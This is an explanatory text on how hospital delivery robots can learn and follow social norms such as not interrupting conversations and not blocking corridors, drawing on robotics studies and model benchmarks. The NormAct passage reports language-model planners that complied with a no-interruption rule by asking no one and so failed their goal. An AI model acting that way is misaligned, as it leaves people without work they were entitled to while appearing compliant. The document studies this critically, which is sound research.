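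A norm that treats people as inferior needs a different response. Suppose staff teach the robot to wait while doctors talk but to drive between cleaners who are talking. Malle and Rosen's team suggest that a robot could point out inconsistencies in the feedback people give it, which might prompt them to discuss their own biases. The team had not yet tested this in full. The robot should wait for the cleaners too, whether or not the staff change their minds, because waiting does not disadvantage the doctors and no majority on the ward is entitled to decide otherwise.

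The procedure reduces paternalism but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody still has to make the final decision. Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, argue that people and machines may have to negotiate norms as they work together, because a norm stored inside the system can be incomplete. For a linen robot, people will do most of the negotiating with each other. The night staff and the two blind patients could try several sounds in the corridor one evening, while somebody lies in the nearest bed and reports whether each one would wake them.

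## Finding out and teaching the norms of a place

Once a hospital has decided whose wishes count, someone has to learn what those people want and teach it to the robot. In 2020, Malle and colleagues published a method for doing this in stages. Researchers ask the community about its norms, store the answers in a program, and let people correct the program in a kind of game before putting it in a robot that moves. At the time, the team had run experiments on the first stage but had not tested the whole sequence.

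### Asking what the norms are

In one experiment, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". On average they produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per place, with fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

In another study, 100 people saw a place with 14 actions and pressed Yes or No for each. Half the actions came from the lists for other places. People recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the place more than 90% of the time, although far fewer people had typed some of them unprompted. A ward should therefore ask open questions, which bring up norms the designers never thought of, and yes/no questions, which show how many people share each norm.

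People recognised prohibitions more slowly than prescriptions, and accepted more than two thirds of the prohibitions borrowed from other places. Prohibitions were also less specific to one place, with 37 of the 80 leading ones appearing for only one of the eight places, compared with 70 of the 80 leading prescriptions. So the prohibitions a robot learns on one ward will probably apply better to the next ward than the prescriptions will.

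### Teaching by proposal and correction

The answers go into a starting norm base, which Malle and colleagues picture as a cube with contexts along one edge, actions along another and strengths of demand along the third. When the robot enters the corridor, it uses only the slice for corridors and treats any action with no entry there as irrelevant. This saves a lot of computing, but the robot can't tell a prohibited action from a harmless one if everybody forgot to mention the prohibition.

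The robot starts with broad contexts and divides them as it learns. For example, "be quiet in a patient's room" seems to contradict "answer the patient's question" until the robot treats a room where the patient has just asked a question as a separate context.

Members of the community then play the norm-learning game. A teacher tells the program where it is and what its task is, for example that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones her medication. The program proposes a series of actions, and the teacher comments on them. No robot carries out the actions during the game, so a bad proposal harms nobody.

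The program has to determine what sort of mistake a comment is about. It may have the wrong context ("No, we aren't in the patient room"). It may lack a norm, such as the need for the chief physician's permission before collecting pain medication. Or it may have the right norms but rank them wrongly, and propose walking through an open door before announcing itself. If it treated a comment about being in the wrong room as one about the strength of a norm, it would make a correct norm wrong.

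Later rounds of the game take place in virtual reality, where teachers can see the corridor and the robot. The physical robot comes last, once it has passed its acceptance tests.

### What each source of evidence misses

DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017), an announcement from the American defence research agency that funded an earlier project led by Malle, says that people learn norms by observation, inference and instruction. It adds that the uncertainty in this evidence makes norms very hard for machines to learn. A robot on a ward has four main sources of evidence about norms.

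| Source | Example on the ward | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | The manager tells the robot not to stop in doorways | Whatever is too obvious to mention, and exceptions nobody has thought of |
| Watching behaviour | Porters keep to the right | Whether anybody minds, and whether the same applies to a robot |
| Watching sanctions | A nurse tells off a visitor for phoning in the corridor | Norms that nobody breaks, and disapproval too faint to detect |
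| Asking | "May I wait here?" | Norms the robot has no reason to ask about |

Watching is an especially poor way to learn prohibitions, because an action the robot never sees may be forbidden or just useless. If it observes 1,000 trolley trips and never sees a porter park across a patient's door, it can conclude with 95% confidence that this happens on fewer than about three trips in 1,000, but not that anybody forbids it. Sanctions would show that it is forbidden, but they are rare on a well-behaved ward. Teachers don't reliably mention prohibitions either, because they tend to think of prescriptions first. The game helps because the program can propose a forbidden action and be told that it is forbidden. Interviewers can also ask staff what a robot must never do there.

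Current models learn poorly from watching others, even when sanctions are visible. In *NormGym*, a newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden norm, and a red cross appears over anyone who breaks it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, then completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. The best human performances averaged 88%. The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other people's, and hardly at all after watching others comply.

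GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, inferred that it had to stay six squares away from members of other groups. It kept this rule even after observing others come closer 173 times without punishment, until the community punished one of its own moves. Most human participants said they had learned by watching others, or from both watching others and making their own mistakes. A ward robot that learned as these models do would have to learn the ward's norms largely by breaking them in front of patients.

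### Four robots that learned or used norms

Engineers had tried each of these sources on robots or in robot software before 2026. In *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning* (Johnson and Kuipers, 2018), a robotic wheelchair called Vulcan learned by watching pedestrians. It drove around buildings at the University of Michigan and recorded how far each pedestrian was from the left and right walls. It divided the width of the corridor into strips, counted the people in each, and added a penalty to its route planning for using the unpopular strips. Because it stored positions as fractions of the width, it could apply what it learned in one corridor to any other.

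The researchers then ran the wheelchair for about 90 minutes with the learned norm and 90 minutes without it, among people who did not know about the experiment. The wheelchair passed oncoming pedestrians on the customary side in 59.5% of 42 encounters without the norm and 88.5% of 61 encounters with it. The norm did not change how close the wheelchair came to people, so the benefit was that its movements were more predictable.

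This is a good result from simple counting, but the wheelchair treated any bias in people's positions as a norm. If a row of parked beds had forced everybody to the right, it would have learned keeping right as a norm. Pedestrians also walked 15 to 20 centimetres further to the right when the wheelchair followed the norm. Johnson and Kuipers think its behaviour encouraged people to follow the norm too, though the pedestrians may just have been making room. Either way, a robot that kept counting would be recording positions that it had partly influenced.

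A robot can learn more from corrections than from positions. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018), a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and somebody says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick up the mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The system stores all three. From several corrections, it searches for a simple rule, such as "do not throw away anything that somebody owns", that covers the forbidden objects and leaves out the allowed ones.

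In simulations with 20 blocks, three owners and three hidden rules, the system learned from being told which actions were allowed on which blocks. The rules it learned were right 99.5% of the time when it was told about every block, 94.5% when it was told about half, and 78.7% when it was told about a quarter. Allowing every action would have been right 58.3% of the time. On a real robot, after one reprimand over a red object, the system left the other red objects alone. It had guessed, correctly but from too little evidence to be sure, that they belonged to the same person.

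In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had the social robot Pepper learn norms by asking questions. They drove it to ten places at Penn State University, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place, Pepper looked around, guessed the type of room and had a person confirm or correct the guess. It then asked up to three yes/no questions about which of its six actions, such as talking loudly or walking, were allowed there. The questions took about ten seconds per room. Pepper recognized four of the five rooms of a new type as new, and correctly identified four of the five rooms of a familiar type.

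Pepper chose its questions at random, so it never found out whether it could walk in a library. One of the experimenters typed all the answers, and the robot did not yet use the norms to decide what to do. The study therefore shows that a robot can collect norms this way, but not that it behaves better afterwards.

The last of the four, *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024), combined a language model with explicit norms. In the study, 25 people talked to two versions of Nao, a small humanoid robot, that used the same language model. One version simply replied, while the other also had handwritten rules, such as greeting a person who comes within social distance, speaking quietly when the conversation turns personal, and addressing a captain formally.

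The version with rules behaved as intended in 77% of cases, averaged over five tasks. It greeted 96% of participants correctly but detected which object interested them only 52% of the time. It always deferred to a participant who put on a captain's hat, but in 11 cases it did so at the wrong time, because the hat was lying on the table and the rule required only that it be visible. Participants rated this version's behaviour as clearly more appropriate, but it also started conversations and asked questions, so the higher ratings can't be attributed to the norms alone.

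SONAR also divides the work of learning sensibly between people and the robot. People write the rule, for example "keep your voice low", and the robot learns from observation what counts as low. In simulations, it learned such values from as few as ten examples for each type of situation, even when the researchers mislabelled a fifth of the situations. But it did not learn new rules, and the experiment with people did not include learning these values. Given the rule "slow down near people", a linen robot could use the same approach to learn what speed counts as slow on a particular ward.

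### How far a correction reaches

A robot can't be sure which rule to learn from a correction given without a reason. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that puts a glass of water next to a laptop, near the edge of a table. Somebody says, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from laptops or away from edges. If the laptop is later moved to the middle of the table, the first rule would allow the glass in its original spot, but the second would still forbid it. Zhang and colleagues call the range of situations to which a correction applies its *reach*.

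If their system has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene, it follows that verdict. Otherwise, it combines three predictions: one from similar past cases, one from about 1,800 possible rules, and one from a statistical model that can pick up patterns those rules don't cover. It gives the most weight to whichever has best predicted people's past verdicts.

The system also records separately whether a movement worked and whether the action was acceptable. A linen robot that gets stuck on its way into a store room has learned nothing about whether it is allowed in. If it treated every failure as disapproval, it would soon infer prohibitions that don't exist.

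On 150 simulated sites, the system took 12.4 wrong actions per 100 jobs in unfamiliar scenes, compared with 15.1 for a memory of past cases alone. When scenes repeated often, the rates were 6.9 and 9.4. The gains are modest, and the feedback came from a program, not from people.

The system did worse when the rule changed without warning and scenes repeated, because it relied on memories from before the change. Deleting old approvals that a new correction contradicted helped only slightly. In a small comparison, an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol, with its own memory and editable rules, handled changed rules slightly better. It attempted 9 wrong actions in 120 jobs, compared with the system's 13, but asked 11 questions, compared with 6. Neither is good enough to detect on its own that a ward has changed its customs.

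None of these corrections came with a reason. People on a ward can give one, and a few words, such as "not there, he can't get his wheelchair past", largely show how widely the correction applies. Staff should be trained to give a reason with each correction, and the robot can ask for one if they don't.

### Keeping track of uncertain evidence

A robot that hears from several people needs a way to combine what they tell it. Pepper used intervals from *Dempster-Shafer theory*, which distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The lower end is the weight of evidence for the claim, and the upper end is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. Before anyone has told the robot anything, the interval is [0, 1].

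Suppose the claim is that the linen robot may wait in the alcove beside room 9. A nurse says it may, and the robot gives her word a weight of 0.6. The other 0.4 allows for her answer being unreliable, which would leave the matter open rather than count against the claim. A porter agrees, with a weight of 0.5. The matter stays open only if both answers are unreliable, and the weight for that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The evidence for the claim is therefore 0.8, and with no evidence against it, the interval is [0.80, 1.00].

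Then a cleaner says that the robot may not wait there, with a weight of 0.3. The robot multiplies the weights for each combination:

| | Cleaner's "no" holds (0.3) | Cleaner's answer leaves it open (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Waiting is allowed (0.8)** | contradiction: 0.24 | allowed: 0.56 |
| **Still open (0.2)** | not allowed: 0.06 | open: 0.14 |

The claim can't be both true and false, so Dempster's rule discards the 0.24 assigned to that contradiction and divides the remaining weights by their total, 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The evidence for the claim becomes 0.56 / 0.76, or about 0.74, and the evidence against it becomes 0.06 / 0.76, or about 0.08. The new interval is [0.74, 0.92].

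Like a confidence interval, this interval narrows as answers come in, even if people disagree. Ten yeses and ten noes, each with a weight of 0.5, give almost exactly [0.50, 0.50]. A robot that has heard nothing has [0, 1], so the designer can at least tell the two cases apart, but should also log the discarded contradiction.

The rule assumes that sources are independent. Two nurses repeating what the manager told them should count as one source, and a nurse who gives the same answer five times at a weight of 0.5 would push the lower end to 0.97 if her answers were counted separately. Nobody's weight should be 1, because two certain and opposite answers contradict each other completely, and the robot would have to divide by zero to combine them.

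Pepper did treat its first answers as certain, and it updated them differently. When the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted in one library but was permitted in another, the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Other entries stand at [0.5, 1], apparently because the experimenter said yes first. The order of the answers shouldn't affect the result. It might also have been better to keep the two answers separate, since two libraries can have different rules.

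### When to ask instead of act

Zhang and colleagues let their system ask up to three questions per site, when the best available action had a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 of being acceptable. Below 0.25 it held off, since its best idea was probably wrong. In unfamiliar scenes, it asked an average of 1.65 questions per site, compared with 2.79 for memory alone.

The upper limit makes sense given the costs they chose. Say that an acceptable action is worth 1, an unacceptable one costs *c*, and a question costs *q*. If an answer always leads to an acceptable action, asking is worth 1 − *q*. Acting with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Asking is therefore better when

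*p* < 1 − *q* / (1 + *c*)

Their tests deducted 1 for a mistake and 0.5 for a question, which gives a confidence threshold of exactly 0.75. If a mistake were nine times as bad as a success is good, as it might be outside an operating theatre, the robot should ask unless it was 95% sure. A designer should set a separate threshold for each norm on a ward, according to how much harm a violation would do.

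A cautious robot can compare the lower end of the interval with the threshold. If the interval is [0.74, 0.92], it should ask about the alcove even if the threshold is only 0.75. The interval's width helps it choose whom to ask. If the interval is wide, almost any member of staff can help. A narrow interval near the middle means that people disagree, so one more opinion won't settle the question and the robot should tell the ward manager about the disagreement. Malle and colleagues also suggest a minimum strength of demand, such as 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, below which the robot must consult a supervisor before trading one norm against another.

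Ayub and Wagner limited Pepper to three questions per room because more would annoy people. A linen robot can save most of its questions for a quiet moment at the end of a shift and use its waiting place until then. It should check its prohibitions before it asks anything, as in the case of the visitor who wanted a patient's chart.

### How teaching goes wrong

A robot can mistake one person's preference for a norm. A nurse who hates the robot's chime may tell it to be quiet, though her colleagues rely on the chime to know the robot is coming. Malle and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards, doesn't distinguish between pleasing one person and following a community's norm. The system by Tan and colleagues handles direct instructions more carefully. It doesn't extend "Don't touch my stuff!" to everybody's stuff, and it looks for exceptions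 the speaker may have left out. The linen robot could store the nurse's request under her name, silence the chime near her, and apply the request to the whole ward only after several colleagues ask for the same.

A robot can also apply a rule in the wrong room. Pepper misjudged two of its ten rooms, and without a person to correct it, it would have applied the wrong norms there or asked for norms it already had. A hospital robot has a map, so it will usually know which room it is in, but it still has to decide how widely a new rule applies. Applying a prohibition too broadly usually just makes the robot take a detour, while applying a permission too broadly can put it at the bedside of someone who is dying. It should therefore apply new prohibitions broadly and new permissions only in the places where someone gave them, until staff confirm otherwise.

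Some people who teach robots will lie. Ayub and Wagner assume that people answer truthfully, and Tan and colleagues in effect assume the same. In Tan and colleagues' demonstration, the robot refuses a second user's order to throw away an object that belongs to the first. The second user then claims that the object is his alone, and the robot throws it away. Tan and colleagues present this as flexibility, but a thief could deceive the robot with the same claim.

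As a partial safeguard, CRAFT prevents anything the robot learns from relaxing a rule the site has declared. A hospital could go further by letting anyone make the robot more cautious but allowing only named staff to lift a prohibition. A visitor could still misuse this by banning the robot from every corridor, so restrictions from people the robot doesn't recognize should expire at the end of the day unless a member of staff confirms them.

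## Not interrupting a conversation

The linen robot can break the norm "Do not interrupt people who are talking" in two ways. It can drive silently between two nurses, or it can keep well clear of them and call out that the linen has arrived. A designer should therefore write two narrow norms: do not pass through a conversation group, and do not speak to someone who is engaged. To follow the first, the robot needs to know where people are and which way they face. To follow the second, it has to judge what somebody is paying attention to, which is harder. The second norm also applies to people on their own, such as a nurse counting out tablets.

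### The space between people who are talking

People who stop to talk arrange themselves in a recognisable way. Adam Kendon, who studied face-to-face interaction, called this arrangement an *F-formation*, short for "facing formation". *F-formation Detection* (Setti, Russell and colleagues, 2014) quotes his definition, in which people position themselves so that they have "equal, direct, and exclusive access" to the space between them.

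An F-formation has three zones. The *o-space* is the empty area in the middle that everybody faces. The *p-space* is the narrow ring around it that holds the people and some of their belongings. The *r-space* is the area beyond that ring, which the members watch and which people cross when they join or leave. The survey *Detecting socially interacting groups using f-formation* (2021) also places silent listeners and outsiders in the r-space.

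A robot that crosses the o-space intrudes even if it touches nobody and makes no noise, because the group's access to that space is exclusive. A robot can also interrupt from the r-space. If it parks just behind a nurse's shoulder, it is where a person would stand to join in, so the group will probably look round to see why it is there.

Two people talking may face each other, stand at right angles or stand side by side, while larger groups form circles, semicircles and rough rectangles. People often stand side by side against a wall, so a robot in a corridor will often encounter this arrangement. Software that detects only people facing each other will miss it.

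### How software finds a group

Setti and colleagues wrote a program that finds groups from each person's position and head direction. Feet would be a better guide, because people turn their heads freely while they talk, but cameras rarely get a clear view of feet. The program marks a point a fixed distance in front of each person. When people are talking to each other, their points fall close together. The program then looks for the grouping with the lowest cost:

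*J* = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ²) / σ² + *G*

Here *d*₁ is the distance from the first person's point to the centre of their group, σ sets how much scatter the program tolerates, and *G* is the number of groups, counting anyone alone as a group of one. Without *G*, putting everyone in a group of their own would always score best.

Suppose two nurses face each other 1.2 m apart, the program marks a point 0.6 m in front of each, and σ is 0.5 m. Both points land on the midpoint between the nurses, so treating them as one group scores 1 and treating them separately scores 2. The program picks the lower score, which is one group. If one nurse turns her back, her point is 1.2 m from her colleague's point. The squared distances from the two points to their midpoint now add up to 0.72, so one group scores 0.72 / 0.25 + 1 = 3.88. Separate groups still score 2, so the program separates the nurses.

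The method does not distinguish between two people chatting and two people reading the same notice if they stand 0.6 m apart and face the same way. In both cases, the same sum gives 1.72 for them as one group, so the program groups them.

Because of another term in the full version, the program tends to leave a person out of the group if somebody else stands between that person and the group's centre.

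Setti and colleagues tested the program on more than 1,000 images from five collections, including a cocktail party and an area with vending machines. They report an *F1 score* from 0 to 1, which combines the share of detected groups that are real with the share of real groups detected. The program scored 0.89 when it only had to get about two thirds of a group's members right, and 0.71 when it had to get all of them right. A delivery robot needs to come close to the stricter standard, because if it overlooks one of five people, it may drive between her and the other four. Pairs, which are probably the groups a corridor robot meets most, were also hard to detect. On the cocktail party images, the strict score was 0.59 for pairs and 0.94 for groups of six.

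Those images came from fixed cameras. A robot sees people from lower down, where they block one another from view. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked from a robot's viewpoint in *Where Should I Join?*, although their robot had to join groups rather than avoid them. Given a description of a group, such as "the queue in front of the vending machine", the system picks out its members and a suitable place to stand. It scored 0.81 for finding the right members and took 0.94 seconds. GPT-5.5, given worked examples, scored 0.83 but took 5.5 seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 5.5 m in that time, which could be enough to reach the nurses before it detected that they were talking.

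The faster system, running on a four-legged robot, joined groups in 18 of 20 trials without hitting anyone. A linen robot could use the same first step, though it would have to find every group in view without anyone describing the groups to it. The system picks out possible groups by how close together people are, and in one scene it failed because a customer had left twice the usual gap in a queue.

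### Planning a route round the group

A typical route planner divides the floor map into small cells, gives each one a penalty, and searches for the path with the lowest total penalty. To keep the robot out of a conversation, a designer can draw a circle round the group and either raise the penalty of the cells inside or block them entirely.

Raising the cost still allows the robot to cross the group. If crossing costs as much as driving 20 m, the robot will go between the nurses whenever the way round is more than 20 m longer. Closing the cells makes the robot wait or turn back instead. A sensible compromise is to close the circle itself and raise the cost of a buffer around it, so that the robot keeps its distance when there is room and comes a little closer when there isn't.

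Whether the robot can get round a conversation depends on its width and the distances involved. Suppose two people stand 1.2 m apart near one wall, with their midpoint 0.5 m from it. A circle centred on the midpoint and passing through both people has a radius of 0.6 m. If the robot is 0.6 m wide and keeps a buffer of 0.6 m outside the circle, its centre must stay at least 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 m from the midpoint.

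In a corridor 2.4 m wide, the far wall is 1.9 m from the midpoint. The robot's centre can't come within 0.3 m of that wall, which leaves 1.6 m. The robot fits, with 10 cm to spare for handrails and for errors in estimating where people are. A corridor 2.0 m wide leaves only 1.2 m, which is 30 cm too little. The narrowest corridor that works is 2.3 m wide.

Before making the robot wait in the narrower corridor, the designer should check whether a circle is the right shape. Two people 1.2 m apart whose midpoint is only 0.5 m from the wall must be standing roughly along the wall. If they face each other, they mostly use the strip between them, while the circle extends 0.6 m into the corridor, where nobody is standing. If the designer protects only that strip and the people's bodies, allowing 0.25 m from the middle of a body to the shoulder, the robot's centre needs 0.25 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.15 m,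 and the robot can just get past. If the two people have turned to stand at an angle, with the open side towards the corridor, their shared space extends into the robot's path, and the circle is the safer choice. The robot already has their head directions, so it can use them to choose between the shapes.

A smaller buffer would also help, within limits. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, show an "intimate" distance of 0.45 m around a person and a "personal" distance of 1.2 m. They accept that a robot may have to come closer than usual in a narrow corridor. A designer could let the robot enter the personal zone at low speed but keep it out of the intimate zone.

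When the nurses stand at opposite walls, the space they share spans the corridor, so no choice of shape helps. The robot has to wait or ask. It should wait a few metres back, outside the r-space and clear of any doorway, so that nobody thinks it wants to join in.

### Judging whether someone can be interrupted

Researchers call a person's openness to interruption at a given moment *interruptibility*. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues built a mobile robot that estimated interruptibility using its own camera (*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, 2018). The robot recorded where a person was looking (at the robot, to the side or down), the angles of their arms and head, and nearby objects such as a cup, a laptop or a phone. A statistical model then labelled the person interruptible or not, and the robot approached once the label had stayed "interruptible" for 2.5 seconds.

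In the experiment, 42 people built structures out of wooden blocks and took breaks, while the robot kept coming in to ask for help with its own building. For a third of them, the robot approached at random times. For another third, it used the model to decide when to approach. For the rest, a hidden human operator watched the robot's video and made that decision.

| | Random | Model | Human operator |
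|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions that came during a building task | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Average wait before approaching a busy person | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
| Average wait before approaching an idle person | 19 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Median delay before a busy person began helping | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Median rating for timing and consideration (2 to 10) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The model was clearly better than chance, and people noticed the difference. But almost a third of its interruptions still came at a bad time. The operators worked only from the robot's video, so the video contained the necessary information, but the model did not use it.

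Bad timing did not reduce the number of tasks people completed, partly because they ignored the robot when they were busy. This offers little reassurance for a hospital, because a nurse who loses count of tablets has to start again, whereas someone building a tower of blocks can look up and still see where the next block goes. Banerjee and colleagues call for research on mental tasks as well as manual ones.

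The study also shows that such a model can perform much worse in a new setting. An earlier version was almost perfect on images from a kitchen, but its F1 score was only 0.79 in pilot runs of the building task. Adding body posture and training on data from the new setting raised this to 0.87. A hospital should expect to collect its own examples and to label phone use carefully. Half the participants used their phones during breaks, which the study counted as interruptible time. A model trained on such data could learn that people using phones are free, but a nurse on the phone may be talking to a patient's family.

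People disagree about timing too. The two operators had the same instructions, but one never interrupted a building task, while the other liked to send the robot in as people were finishing and sometimes interrupted them too early. Ward staff should therefore do the labelling, and the designers should record the moments on which the staff disagree.

### Asking a vision-language model

Developers can show a vision-language model a video and ask whether the robot should approach, without first training the model on the ward. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, using recordings of a wheeled rubbish bin in a university café. A hidden operator had driven the bin towards people 106 times, including people who were plainly busy or deep in conversation.

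Their software called the large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when a small program detected somebody turning their head towards the robot, or the robot coming within 1.2 m of a person who had not reacted. Gemini then analysed the clip and chose whether to approach, leave or keep probing, which meant moving on slowly while watching for a clearer sign. This cut the number of requests from 487 to 129.

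In the 108 clips triggered by a glance, an expert judged about 74% of the model's actions correct, but only 60% of its descriptions of what people did. So the model often chose well after misreading details. The expert had also helped to label the original recordings, and accepted "keep probing" as correct whenever a scene was ambiguous. A robotic bin that edges closer while uncertain does little harm in a café, but on a ward, edging closer to two people who are talking already interrupts them, so an uncertain robot should stay where it is.

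Newer models still predict people's actions less accurately than people do. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026) used 100 clips from a robot holding a tray to test whether human viewers and six models could predict if a particular person would take something from the tray or put something on it within two seconds. A quarter of the people in the clips did. Human viewers averaged an F1 score of 0.77, and the best model scored 0.57. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.40.

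The best model score came from a single still image. Several larger models did worse with video because they tended to treat anyone approaching as about to use the tray. That would be a serious fault in a corridor, where half the people in view are walking towards the robot. Predicting whether someone will use the tray also differs from judging whether they can be interrupted, since a nurse can be free to talk without intending to touch the robot. A person who walks up and faces the robot is very likely open to a question, but people who don't do this may be open to one too.

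People also differ in how much attention they want. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (Hriscu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), 32 people played a nurse preparing a patient's tray in a simulated hospital. One version of the robot followed them and offered help whenever they turned or moved. The other kept its distance and spoke only when they turned towards it or reached a point where they might need help. Participants rated the insistent version 2.88 out of 5 for intrusiveness and the selective one 1.91. Yet 14 preferred the insistent version, 15 the selective one, and three had no preference. Those who liked the insistent robot found it intrusive but valued its company in an unfamiliar place.

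None of the participants worked in a hospital, and real nurses would probably find a nearby robot less useful than they did. A linen robot also has little help to offer the people it interrupts. It should take the selective approach and wait until somebody looks at it.

### A robot that speaks to nobody

*NormAct* contains a task about interruption, in which the planner is lost and has to ask someone for directions to a place to eat. Some people nearby are talking, and another is standing alone. The three planners made 150 attempts at each level of help.

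| Help given | Norm followed | Joint success | Norm followed, goal missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| Broad reminder | 74.0% | 54.0% | 20.0% |
| The rule itself | 92.7% | 42.7% | 50.0% |

Stating the rule raised compliance by 24 points, but joint success, which requires both following the norm and achieving the goal, fell by 13 points. Under the scoring rules, a planner achieves the goal by speaking to someone in the scene and breaks the norm by approaching the wrong person, so a planner that speaks to nobody follows the norm but misses the goal. With the rule stated, half of all attempts followed the norm but missed the goal. Most of those planners presumably asked no one, since one question to the person standing alone would have satisfied both.

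So the 92.7% partly reflects planners that complied by not speaking to anyone. *NormAct* stated the rule only as a warning not to casually interrupt people in the middle of a conversation, and did not mention asking somebody else. The small trained model's notes probably did, since its training examples included that alternative. With those notes, Gemini 3 Pro reached 74.0% joint success on this task. The comparison is loose, because the table averages three planners, but it suggests writing the norm together with a way to comply: "Do not speak to people who are talking. Ask someone who is free, or wait by the wall and try again in a minute." A linen robot given only the prohibition could comply by waiting all afternoon beside a busy nurses' station, without finishing its task.

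### How to interrupt when it is necessary

It is often best for a robot not to interrupt at all. Most of a linen robot's trips need no speech, because it can leave its load in the store room and message the nurses' station. If a group blocks the corridor, the robot can wait for the minute that the staff have agreed to, since many corridor conversations end by themselves.

After that, the robot has to ask. *How should a robot interrupt a conversation between multiple humans* (2018) describes tests with CommU, a small desktop robot that estimated when a group was open to interruption. People preferred it to a version that ignored the state of the conversation, and they also liked it better when the robot signaled without words before speaking. A trolley could signal by rolling slowly into view and turning on a soft light. It should approach from where at least one person can see it, because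 a voice from behind is startling.

The robot should then wait until somebody looks at it or the talk pauses, and say what it needs in one short sentence to the person who looked. The nurses will know where to move if it says "Excuse me, may I pass on your left?", but if it says only "Excuse me", they have to guess whether it has a delivery for them. Francis and colleagues also suggest that a robot say "excuse me" or "on your left" when a narrow hallway forces it into someone's personal space.

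If nobody answers, the robot should back off and take another route or message staff. The robot in the block-building experiment stood beside people for up to two minutes waiting for a response, which is too long in a corridor. A robot can be justified in skipping most of these steps if it is carrying an emergency drug, but not if it is carrying clean linen.

### Where the detectors go wrong

People can share a space without speaking. A couple waiting outside an operating theatre may sit together in silence for ten minutes. A robot that uses a microphone to detect conversations will miss them, but a program that uses positions will probably group them. This is a good reason not to require speech before treating people as a group.

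Phone calls cause the opposite problem, because the program finds one person standing alone and no group to avoid. The nurse who threatened to kick TUG in the camera was on the phone. A camera can often detect a hand held to an ear, but earphones are easy to miss. If somebody is speaking with nobody nearby, the robot should assume they are on a call.

Several methods of detecting a conversation fail with sign language. Signing makes almost no sound, and a model that looks for gestures may mistake it for a wave inviting the robot over. People who sign may also stand further apart to see each other's hands. With the settings in the earlier example, two people facing each other 2 m apart score 2.28 as one group and 2 as two. The program picks the lower score, so it would separate them and the robot would drive between them. They would lose sight of each other as it passed, whereas people who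 were speaking could carry on. The designers should test the program at these distances with people who sign, and raise σ or lengthen the distance to the marked points if it separates them.

A robot can't easily tell when a conversation has ended, because people rarely leave all at once. A nurse says goodbye, steps back and turns away, then remembers something and turns back. Setti and colleagues worked with single images and left joining and leaving to later research, so their program would stop detecting the group as soon as she turned away. Fang and colleagues' robot changed its destination only after a new member had stayed in the group for three camera frames in a row. A linen robot should wait even longer before deciding that a conversation has ended. If it stays out of the space between the nurses for five seconds after the group seems to have gone, it loses five seconds, but it won't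 be halfway between them when one turns back.

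## Not blocking a pathway

Engineers usually design robots to stop when something fails or the situation is unclear, because a stationary robot can't run anyone over. This works in an open hall, but in a corridor the stopped robot is an obstacle, especially for people who can't squeeze past it, such as wheelchair users and porters pushing beds.

### The robot on the kerb ramp

The best-known case is the Pittsburgh incident that Arnold and Scheutz use to illustrate the spirit of a norm. On 21 October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street on the University of Pittsburgh's campus. In an essay excerpted on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, she describes a knee-high delivery robot sitting on the kerb ramp at the far side. It didn't move as the walk signal ended, and the traffic light turned green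 while she was still in the road. She got out of the road by driving her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which causes a painful jolt and can leave the chair stuck halfway.

The university paused its tests of the robots within two hours of her complaint on Twitter. The next day the manufacturer, Starship Technologies, apologised. According to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), the company explained that its robots were meant to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that junction. After watching the robot's video, the company issued a new statement without the apology. According to Moss's *Food robot testing has resumed*, the company now said that Ackerman had travelled "past the robot without stopping".

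The two accounts are compatible, because a person can mount the kerb in a panic and still get past without stopping. The company also didn't say in its statement that the ramp was free. Starship changed its map anyway to leave more room at the crossing, and the tests resumed that Friday under human supervision.

The robot hit nobody, so it would have passed a test that counted only collisions. Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user, told the student paper that a robot in the middle of the pavement had blocked her that same day. The deafblind lawyer Haben Girma (2020) describes a robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stayed there. These robots seem to have had a rule for stopping near people but no effective one for getting out of their way.

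### How much room the robot leaves

*Clear width* is the width of a path that remains free for people to pass. For a robot parked beside a wall, it is

*c* = *w* − *o* − *g* − *r*

where *w* is the width of the path, *o* is the width of any other obstacle, *g* is the gap between the robot and the wall, and *r* is the robot's width. The gap counts as lost because nobody can use it. If the robot stands in the middle, only the wider of the two gaps beside it counts. In a 1.8 m corridor, a 0.6 m robot in the centre leaves 0.6 m on each side, which is too little for most wheelchairs even though it adds up to 1.2 m.

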